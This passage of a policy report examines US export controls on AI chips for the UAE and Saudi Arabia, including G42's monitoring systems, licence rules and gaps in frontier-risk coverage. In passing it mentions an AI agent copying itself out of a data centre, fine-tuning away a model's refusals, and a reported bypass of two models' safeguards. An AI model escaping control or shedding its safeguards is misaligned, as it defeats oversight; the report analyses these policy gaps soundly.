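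The third explanation is that G42 was under more pressure to reassure Washington. Members of Congress had publicly questioned its ties to China, and it needed American chips. Humain also needs a US licence for its chips, so Saudi Arabia has faced some of the same pressure, but it started with fewer ties to China. Qatar had bought relatively few advanced chips before Qai, and it joined Pax Silica, the US-led group for AI supply chains, without a public dispute like G42's.

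Comparing G42 with TII helps to separate these explanations. Both are in Abu Dhabi, started early and made the same promise in Seoul, but only G42 had the Microsoft agreement and faced questions from Congress, and only G42 published its framework on time. This suggests that partners and American pressure mattered more than an early start. However, this is only one pair of organisations, and TII's managers may have seen less need for a framework because of its move to smaller models.

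Saudi Arabia may also have wanted to impress a different audience. The Riyadh Charter gave it a chance to lead 53 Muslim-majority and other member states, many of which worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. A framework on biological weapons would have done little to impress them. If Humain publishes one anyway, after its chips have arrived and without a partner asking for it, American pressure would explain less of the Gulf companies' behavior than it now seems to.

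## How did US chips for the Gulf come to carry security conditions, and what are they now?

The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips sent to the Gulf since 2023, and it has used them to obtain promises about security, Chinese partners and investment. Since July 2026, the UAE government, G42 and eight American companies have been able to receive the chips in the UAE without a licence, though G42's approval runs out on 6 April 2027 unless Washington renews it. Saudi companies still need licences. G42 keeps its American chips in a secured environment that the State Department calls operational, but in March 2026 G42 was still exploring the monitoring system that would show US partners where the chips are and who uses them.

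### Licences reach the Gulf

BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses chip exports, sorts countries into lettered groups and sets many of its rules by group. Group A:5 contains the closest US partners. D:3 covers countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missiles, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups.

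The US first restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions to slow China's military modernisation, with effect from 17 November 2023. Exporters now needed a licence for many more countries, including those in D:4, an older list concerning missiles, that were not also close partners. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were all in D:4, so the chip rules now applied to them.

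The 2023 rule gave BIS the power to refuse or delay a sale, or to approve it with conditions. It did not specify how a Gulf data centre had to guard its chips, but officials could negotiate conditions with each buyer. US law keeps most information about individual licences confidential, so the public usually learns about the conditions from press releases and leaks.

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies at about the same time, in November 2023, after American lawmakers had questioned those ties. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in February 2024 that the company had already sold all its investments in China. According to Semafor, G42's data centres in the UAE contain only Western hardware, to prevent China from gaining hidden access.

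The security systems partly predate the dispute about China. Semafor traces them to the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that lets US investigators demand customer data from American companies even when the data is abroad. China has similar laws, and the UAE wanted to protect its data from both countries. G42 therefore had its own reasons to build secure data centres, and it later offered Washington much the same security as a reason to sell the company chips.

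Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, so named because they worked it out in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement gave the US government an American company inside G42 with a say in how G42 handled US technology. Microsoft also earns money from the partnership, so it has a financial interest in the company it is meant to check.

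In late 2024, BIS created a way to approve a whole data centre instead of each shipment. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a trusted operator that met the prerequisites could receive nearly all the controlled goods a data centre needed, including advanced chips. Approval therefore depended more on the operator's security than on the details of any one order.

### The diffusion rule

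In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting it reach countries and companies that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations".

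The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, had a national limit of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equalled about 50,000 H100s. Stargate UAE alone is meant to have about 40 times that much computing power.

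A government could double the limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, and small orders did not count towards it. Companies that met American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff screening could apply for much larger allowances. The big American cloud companies could put up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing power in any one country in this middle group. A gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would still have been hard to fit within these limits by 2027.

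The diffusion rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. To store such weights in the Gulf, a laboratory would have needed a licence or had to meet security requirements. Open-weight models were exempt because a licence can't restrict access to weights that anyone can download.

None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it. Officials promised a replacement, but in July 2026 senior Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS formally removed the rule that November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that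 BIS deleted the control on model weights and the scheme for approving whole data centres at the same time.

Washington can still restrict access to a model by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to two of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. An order like this cuts off customers in Abu Dhabi immediately, whatever chips the UAE owns. But it is an emergency measure aimed at one company, and it sets no rules for how data centres protect the model weights they store.

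### From a framework to 35,000 chips

The US and the UAE announced their AI framework on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the diffusion rule. The US Commerce Department published only a four-paragraph text. The US agreed to closer cooperation on technology, starting with the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, and both sides promised to protect the technology through "a set of joint commitments" that the text does not list. They also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days.

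BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions a UAE commitment to match its own projects with investment in American AI infrastructure. The framework therefore tied chips to investment as well as security, unlike the diffusion rule, which in principle offered larger allowances to any company that met its standards.

In October 2025 the US approved chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle and not yet for G42, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Semafor. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask for licences. G42's spokesperson told Semafor that the company's security was built to "meet and exceed license conditions". Semafor thought G42 had little to offer in the negotiations because its security measures already met industry standards.

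The following month, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By a rough estimate, that many chips would use 70 to 140 megawatts, depending on whether Commerce was counting single processors or two-processor modules. Either way, G42's approval covered only a small part of the planned campus.

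Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but Commerce did not say what they were. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance, so some details seem to have been still open when it announced the approvals.

Humain, which was only six months old, got the same number of chips as G42, which had spent two years cutting its Chinese ties, signed binding standards with Microsoft and built its own secured environment. Numbers based on each company's security record would probably have differed, so it seems more likely that American officials wanted to treat two important partners equally and leave the security details for later. The approvals also came after separate American agreements on AI with each country.

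Approval to buy chips does not show that they have arrived. The clearest public figures on deliveries come from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. It had licences from the Trump administration for the equivalent of another 60,400. The A100 is older and much weaker than the GB300, so the number of physical chips is smaller. Epoch AI estimated that Stargate UAE had no capacity running a year later.

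### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs its licensed American chips in the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), which is mainly a set of rules about who can enter a data centre, who can log in to its machines and what the operator has to record. G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and UAE governments, and that the RTE's controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that American federal agencies use. Following the principles is weaker than being certified against the full catalogue, because G42 can choose how to apply the principles.

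Semafor reports that G42 restricts entry to its data centres, screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. The company encrypts data to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard that has since been replaced by a newer one. It also keeps the computers physically separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras. Otherwise, an intruder could reach the chips through a cheap camera with poor software, which is often easier to break into than a server.

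Sensors and logs then show what happens inside. Semafor reports that G42 can watch for unusual changes in computing use in real time, including signs that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. A large training run is fairly easy to detect because it keeps thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate for weeks, while ordinary chatbot use rises and falls during the day. But OpenAI training a commercial model might look much like another customer training one for an army, so G42 also needs to know who the customer is.

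Much of this comes from G42 itself, and the US government has confirmed a narrower claim. After the first meeting of the US-UAE working group on 26 March 2026, the State Department acknowledged G42's progress in building its "already operational" RTE and said that both countries regarded it as a "gold-standard framework", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*. It also mentioned G42's efforts to improve the RTE to meet requirements the two countries had agreed, which suggests that the RTE was not yet finished.

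The State Department's praise is weaker evidence that the controls work than an inspection report would be. Jacob Helberg, the department's undersecretary for economic affairs, chaired the meeting with the UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, and part of Helberg's job is to promote the partnership. BIS is better placed to know whether the controls work, because it promised to monitor G42's compliance and has an export control officer in the UAE. G42 describes the RTE as auditable, but in its announcement it does not name an auditor or promise to publish any results.

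The working group first met ten months after the governments agreed to set it up. Officials from the US Commerce, Energy, Defence and Treasury departments took part. The UAE said it wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards while keeping its "sovereign decision-making". The US promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

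### The Common Operating Picture

The RTE is meant to keep intruders out. In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to build the Common Operating Picture (COP), which is meant to show US partners continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Under a normal licence, an exporter states where the chips are going and officials may check later, whereas the COP's evidence would come from the machines themselves.

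G42 didn't specify in its announcement how it would check a chip's location. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with a list, but they would have to keep visiting. Another method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a request that only one chip can answer, using a secret key stored in its hardware, and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, could not reply to a server there in less than 60 milliseconds.

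This would catch someone who had moved the chips to China, but not someone in China using chips in Abu Dhabi remotely. G42 plans to deal with use separately, through cryptographic tracking. In a typical system of this kind, each machine signs a record of its work with its own key, and each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so an auditor can tell if anyone later deletes or changes a record.

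G42 mentions "token-level tracking" but does not define the term. A token could be one of the pieces of text a model processes and generates, in which case the system would measure how much each customer uses a model. It could also be a digital pass that authorises a job. Either kind of tracking would make it harder for an operator to hide work but would not expose a customer who lied about who it was working for.

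| Measure | G42's account | Public statements by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | In use, with access controls, staff screening and logging | "Already operational"; G42 is still improving it |
| COP | Announced as an intention in February 2026 | G42 and US partners were "exploring" it in March 2026 |
| Location checks | Planned as part of the COP | Covered only by the general statement on the COP |
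| Cryptographic tracking of use | Planned | None in the account of the March meeting |

The UAE Embassy has since described the COP as a pilot, which is further along than "exploring" but well short of covering every chip. G42 hopes that other members of Pax Silica will copy it. The case for doing so would be more convincing if G42 first published the pilot's results, such as how many chips it covered and whether testers managed to fool it.

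### The rule of July 2026

BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to the much more favorable A:5 in the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on 10 July 2026. Squire Patton Boggs, in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, calls the UAE's place in A:5 unique because the country belongs to none of the four traditional international groups for controlling exports of sensitive goods.

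Leaving D:3 and D:4 mostly affects weapons and related equipment. Before the change, for example, an American company could not use a licence exception to send a drone subject to missile-technology controls to a trade show in the UAE. Being in A:5 lets exporters use a broader exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), to send certain military items, satellites and equipment for nuclear power without an individual licence if they keep records and meet other conditions. BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year.

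The UAE's move to country group A:5 could have let anyone there receive AI chips without a licence. For the lower of BIS's two performance classes of advanced chip, the licence requirement covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 but excluded any country in A:5. The requirement for the higher class formally applied worldwide, but BIS was enforcing it mainly in the same D groups. BIS therefore named the UAE in both requirements to keep them in force there, then exempted a list of approved recipients.

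| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA for other sensitive goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
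| MGX | No | No | BIS intends to review its licence applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | No | Can ask BIS to add them |

Chips can be shipped without a licence only if the company receiving them and every end user are on the list. G42 can buy chips and install them in its own data centre without a licence, but a licence is required if it buys them for a bank in Dubai to install in the bank's own building. The buyer and any middleman do not have to be on the list, so a leasing company could buy chips for G42 to use.

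MBZUAI and TII are not on the list by name. They would have to count as government agencies, get a licence, apply to join the list, or rent computing power from an approved operator. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide on a request, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS looks at a company's compliance systems and track record, but also at American foreign policy interests, so a company with excellent security could still be refused for political reasons.

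The rule sets no new security standard for G42. It doesn't mention the RTE or the COP, and the list doesn't make either a condition of G42's approval. The conditions on the chips approved in November 2025 may still apply to those chips. Morgan Lewis expects the security systems that Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what the US government asks of others. But for new chips, G42's main reason to keep its promises seems to be that its approval expires in April 2027, and officials can let it lapse if they dislike what they see before then.

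Being on the list does not exempt G42 from BIS's separate rules about dangerous uses and forbidden users. For instance, it could not pass its licence-free chips to a blacklisted Chinese company.

BIS publicly gave several reasons that have little to do with chip security, including the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the American military campaign against Iran and its large investments in the United States. BIS also called the UAE "a regional leader" in export controls. The sentence on MGX was more controversial. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision because MGX had used a Trump family company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment.

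### "Become U.S. companies"

In its explanation of the July rule, BIS writes that if G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. BIS does not define the phrase. The legal text that follows does not mention American ownership and states only that the approval expires unless BIS gives notice. Becoming U.S. companies might therefore not be enough by itself to keep the approval, and BIS could still renew it if they remained Emirati.

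Export control experts interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such language. G42 might satisfy the condition by registering in an American state, which would be easy but change little. It might sell a majority stake to Americans, and Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about doing so. It could also put its most sensitive work under a separate American board. G42 replied that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

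The experts had three explanations for the clause, which could all be true. Washington may want a way out if chips or knowledge leak to China, something to bargain with when it discusses the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion of investment, or a stake in a valuable company, as it took in Intel. A vague condition with a deadline helps a negotiator because the other side can't be sure how to meet it.

American ownership would also damage one of G42's main products, which the company calls sovereign AI. A foreign government runs its AI on G42's machines but keeps legal and political control of it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer, because US investigators with a warrant could demand the data. G42 built its secure systems partly to avoid this problem.

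The UAE has some bargaining power too. Microsoft and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, own shares in G42 and want its supply of chips to continue. Emirati funds also own shares in the American laboratories that buy many of these chips. A sudden refusal in April 2027 would hurt American companies as well as G42.

### Renting chips from abroad

The July list controls who may receive chips, but a data centre can let someone use a chip without handing it over. For years BIS had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power, since the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for Chinese companies that rented American chips in other countries.

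On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close the gap, and it took effect four days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based, or with a parent company, in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 0.05% of the computing power planned for Stargate UAE.

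The rule also applies to chips already installed. If G42 took on a large Chinese customer next year, its existing chips could need a new authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted systems used only to recommend products to shoppers or content to social media users.

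G42's approved status would not exempt it from the new control, because BIS put that control among the rules on dangerous uses that the July list does not override. The same is true of Microsoft, OpenAI and the other American companies on the list. G42 says it screens its customers and cut its Chinese ties in 2023, so it may have to change little. Intermediaries are a harder case, because the rule also covers a customer outside China who trains a model for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight points out. G42 would therefore have to know whom its customers are training models for.

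Exporters that supply servers must also get enough information about a data centre's customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about any forbidden use. G42 therefore has a commercial reason to finish the COP even if the US government never requires it, since good records of who uses each chip would make its suppliers' checks much easier.

Holland & Knight lists the UAE's licence requirement among the November rule's new measures, although the July rule had already kept one. The difference is probably only formal. In July, BIS relied on the worldwide requirement for the most advanced chips and enforced it in the UAE. In November, BIS abolished the worldwide requirement along with the rest of the diffusion rule, so it needed a separate one for the UAE. The exception for approved recipients remained.

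Saudi Arabia has no such exception. It is still in D:4, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November rule as restoring licence requirements for that group. Humain will therefore have to apply to BIS again for any chips beyond its current approvals. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to become a template for other Gulf partners, and Saudi Arabia is an obvious candidate. For now, the main conditions on Saudi Arabia's chips are the unpublished requirements attached to Humain's licences.

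### Pax Silica

The other American instrument is Pax Silica, a group of countries that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members promise to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from undue foreign access or control. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 as its eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute. Saudi Arabia did not join them, and The National did not list it as a member in June.

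Membership of Pax Silica mostly gives a government regular access to American officials and a chance to join shared projects. The group does not grant licences. The UAE had been a member for six months before BIS changed the country's export status, and Humain received its chip approval without belonging to any such group. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala became a founding member of Pax Silica's investor consortium, alongside Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he still views it favourably.

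At Pax Silica's summit in June 2026, 35 countries and other economies signed a joint statement on AI opportunity. Helberg summed it up as a commitment that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. Pax Silica had 24 member countries at the time, plus the European Union and Taiwan, so some signatories were evidently not members. Saudi Arabia may therefore have signed despite not being a member.

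On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026): the UAE, Qatar, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Saudi Arabia did not sign. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati official who had warned the UN about AI weapons reaching the wrong hands, attended the ceremony for the UAE, according to The National.

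The first category the signatories want to protect is sensitive technology, including goods, software and knowledge, that would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage if it were stolen or transferred. Model weights would fit this description, although the text does not name them. The second category is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and communications networks, which they want to defend from disruption, hostile control and data leaks.

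The declaration has no inspection system or penalties, and it does not require members to adopt anything like the RTE. Five proposed working groups are supposed to work out the detail. One would deal with the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and another with safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security. G42 wants the COP to become a model for all members, and the UAE could propose this in these working groups. Saudi Arabia would have to join or negotiate separately with Washington to have a say.

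## Do the chip conditions address frontier AI risk, or only diversion to China?

The published conditions on American chips in the Gulf are mostly about diversion. They restrict who may receive the chips and who may rent them, and some of the security measures also make it harder to steal model weights. None of the published conditions requires an approved company to test a model for dangerous capabilities, however much computing power the company uses to train it. The licences that G42 and Humain received in November 2025 have secret terms, which may require more.

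The US government came closer to regulating frontier risk in June 2026, when it restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because of their capabilities. But the restriction still depended on users' nationality, and the government lifted it after 18 days.

### Six threats

The table shows whether the conditions address each of six threats. "Covered" means a rule deals with the threat, whether or not the rule works. "Partly" means it deals with some cases or helps indirectly. "Unknown" means the terms are unpublished. The last row is for guidelines that BIS published with the diffusion rule in January 2025 and deleted in November 2026.

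| Condition | Smuggled chips | Remote use by barred parties | Theft of model weights | Misuse by an approved customer | Dangerous model trained by an approved customer | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list, July 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rules on barred users and dangerous uses | Covered | Partly | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Not covered |
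| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Licence terms, November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RTE | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| COP (planned) | Partly | Partly | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deleted guidelines, January 2025 | Covered | Partly | Covered | Partly | Partly | Not covered |

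These rules handle smuggling best. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it is in Dubai. The COP would add a check on where the chips are, if G42 finishes it.

The rules on remote use came later. BIS (2025) warned in a policy statement that supplying a data centre might need a licence if the data centre would train models for Chinese companies, but this applied only when the supplier knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* adds that BIS advised suppliers to check more carefully any data centre of 10 megawatts or more, because it could provide enough chips to train models for countries of concern. Since November 2026, large Chinese customers have needed a licence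 for almost any use.

No published rule now in force specifies how G42 must guard model weights. The RTE's locks, staff checks and encryption help, but the deleted guidelines were much more specific. BIS wanted approved data centres to keep the weights of the most powerful closed models on machines that no other organisation used. An accredited outside assessor would have had to confirm each site's security every year. A company from the United States or a close ally would have had to own or operate any site in the UAE that stored these weights, so G42 would have needed a foreign partner.

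BIS also wanted operators to limit how fast information could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could copy the weights out in six months or less, the operator had to replace the connection with a narrow one, such as one that only answers questions. At about 63 kilobytes a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take six months. Ordinary text replies need far less than that for each user, so a limit can slow a thief without hurting customers much.

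The export rules already prohibit some misuse, and the controls on weapons uses still apply to companies on the approved list. But the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register loosened one of these controls. BIS moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4, which ended some restrictions on exports there for missile systems, including drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

These controls depend on what a company knows about how people will use its chips. If someone asks a chatbot in an Abu Dhabi data centre for help with a pathogen, that person isn't buying chips, and the data centre's operator probably won't know about the conversation. When BIS upgraded the UAE, it praised the country's commitment to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of American technology but did not define misuse. The 2025 guidelines listed some examples, including unlawful surveillance and censorship.

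No published condition addresses loss of control. The RTE's separate networks might slow an AI agent trying to copy itself elsewhere, because they are meant to block unauthorised programs. They would do less against an agent that an approved customer had already connected to the internet.

### A 90-day training run

Suppose an approved company trains one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 35,000 GB300 chips, the number in the November 2025 approvals. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a large cluster wait much of the time for data or for one another, so assume they average 40 per cent of that speed.

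35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

The company would take about 33 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the diffusion rule's control on model weights. Training its finished model would have taken almost 70 times as much computing power as the main training run of any K2-Horizon model.

The company would still reach 10²⁶ at 15 per cent of full speed, so the result does not depend much on how well it runs its cluster. The definition of a chip matters more. The speed above is for one graphics processor doing the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, but a GB300 module contains two such processors. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the approval as computing power equal to 35,000 GB300 processors. If the Commerce Department meant modules, the total would double to about 5.4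 × 10²⁶.

BIS's rules avoid this problem by adding up TPP instead of counting chips. At 16 bits, each of these processors has a TPP of about 40,000, so the 35,000 approved for G42 total about 1.4 billion. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that, under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, BIS would normally have refused licences above a national limit of 790 million. G42's approval alone was nearly twice that limit, before any increase for a government agreement or an approved data centre.

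No published chip condition would require anyone to test the resulting model. If the chips arrived under the July list, the company could use all of them for a single model without asking BIS, but a Chinese customer renting from the same data centre would reach the licensing threshold at about 300 chips. If the chips arrived under the 2025 licences, the secret terms might limit large training runs or require the company to report them.

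G42 would probably notice the run, because it says the RTE can detect signs of a customer training a very large model. G42 could then ask the customer for safety results, but no published rule requires it to. The cluster in the example is also small compared with what G42 plans. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a full gigawatt of computing capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips. At the same utilisation, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days.

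Under the deleted guidelines, an approved operator would have needed BIS's permission to train this model in the UAE. BIS could have asked for safety tests before agreeing, but the guidelines did not require any. They also allowed an operator to fine-tune an existing model using up to a quarter of the computing power of its original training. For a model at the 10²⁶ line, this is about eight days of work for the example cluster, far more than a developer needs to train away a model's refusals.

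Another large gap in the old weights control was its exemption for open-weight models. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese military. Gibson Dunn notes that the control also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

A requirement to test the model would have to come from somewhere else. In its own framework, G42 promises to test frontier models, but it decides which models count as frontier and whether they pass. If the developer sold the model in the European Union, the EU's AI Act would require the developer to evaluate it, because the training run is 27 times the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If OpenAI trained the model in Abu Dhabi, it might show the model to the US government before release, under a voluntary arrangement President Trump created by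 executive order in June 2026. Only the EU requirement is legally binding, and a developer could avoid it by staying out of the EU market.

### The case that this is only about diversion

American officials mostly describe the conditions as a way to keep the chips from China. Helberg, of the State Department, told a House committee in February 2026 that the COP would assure American policymakers that G42's clusters "are not being accessed improperly". Helberg was answering a question about how to keep American chips out of China, Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Helberg also said that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China, and that most US partners raised similar worries.

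Apple and Oracle got the same approval as OpenAI on the July list, yet they are not among the companies that METR found to have published frontier safety policies. BIS seems to have chosen the American companies for their nationality and their AI business, without asking how they test their models. When other companies apply, it looks at their compliance with export controls, which helps it judge whether they will keep track of the chips.

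However, stopping diversion also reduces some catastrophic risks. A smuggled cluster could train a model for a hostile army in a place where no outside tester could examine it. The rules on weapons uses apply to American and Emirati companies as well as Chinese ones. A government could reasonably decide that the worst dangers come from its enemies and focus most of its effort on those dangers.

This approach assumes that a dangerous model is safe if a friendly country or company has it. That may be fair for a government using AI to find flaws in its own networks, but it is much less convincing for an open-weight model that could help anyone make a virus, or for a model that its own developer cannot control. An American company could cause either kind of harm without sending any chips to China.

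The diffusion rule addressed the training of frontier models more directly. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set its limits for approved local operators to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced dual-use models. The largest models would have stayed in the United States and allied countries, where officials could watch their developers more closely. But developers in the United States would not have had to test their models either, so the rule affected where companies trained frontier models more than how safe the models were.

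### Could the same monitoring verify safety rules?

The best safety argument for the conditions is that they create tools a later agreement could use. Suppose governments agreed that developers must report every training run above 10²⁶ operations and have the model tested before release. Inspectors would first need to know how many chips each data centre has, what the chips have run and for whom. The COP is already meant to provide most of this information.

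In the example, inspectors who knew only the number of chips could calculate that the cluster can do at most 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so they could not rule out a reportable run. But usage logs like the RTE's could show whether the chips had spent five weeks on a single job, and inspectors could then ask the operator to explain.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check, in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Inspectors could later examine a sample of the chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of how it had trained the model. The developer could keep its weights and data mostly private but would find it hard to hide a large training run. The check would also require tracking who owns the chips, because a developer could otherwise train secretly on chips that nobody had counted.

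| Step in a safety check | Existing or planned tool | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | COP | Coverage of every chip, and published evidence that the system works |
| Notice a large training run | RTE | An agreed size at which the operator must report the run |
| Test the model | None | An independent tester with access to the weights, and a standard for passing |
| Check that customers use the tested version | TRACE, the standard that TII helped found | Adoption by chipmakers and data centres |
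| Stop a dangerous release | BIS can withhold future chips | Direct authority to delay or block the release |

Most of the missing pieces are decisions governments have not made, rather than technology. Someone would have to choose the threshold, pay the testers and decide what happens when a model fails. BIS employs people who understand smuggling networks, but testing a model for biological risk would need biologists and AI researchers from another agency. The testers would also need to share some results with the UAE, which would otherwise host inspections without learning from them.

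American companies may object to monitoring more than G42 does. OpenAI would not want a data centre's owner or a foreign official to read its customers' conversations or copy its training methods. Signed records that give only the size and duration of each job would help protect this information, but they would also make it easier to disguise one large run as many small ones. Washington would have to accept the same monitoring at home, because otherwise a laboratory could avoid it by training in Texas and sending the finished weights to Abu Dhabi.

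Counting operations would also miss some dangers. A company could make an existing model much better at biology with a training run too small to report, and agents can cause damage long after training ends. A safety agreement would therefore need tests of models in use as well as records of how developers trained them. Still, the UAE has accepted in principle that a foreign government can monitor its most valuable computers, which few countries have done. Adding a safety rule to such a system would be easier than starting from nothing, although no American official has publicly proposed it.

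### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to models instead of chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

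The government was worried about cyberattacks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who used it could supposedly find unknown software flaws and produce working attack code. Lutnick warned in a letter obtained by Reuters that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

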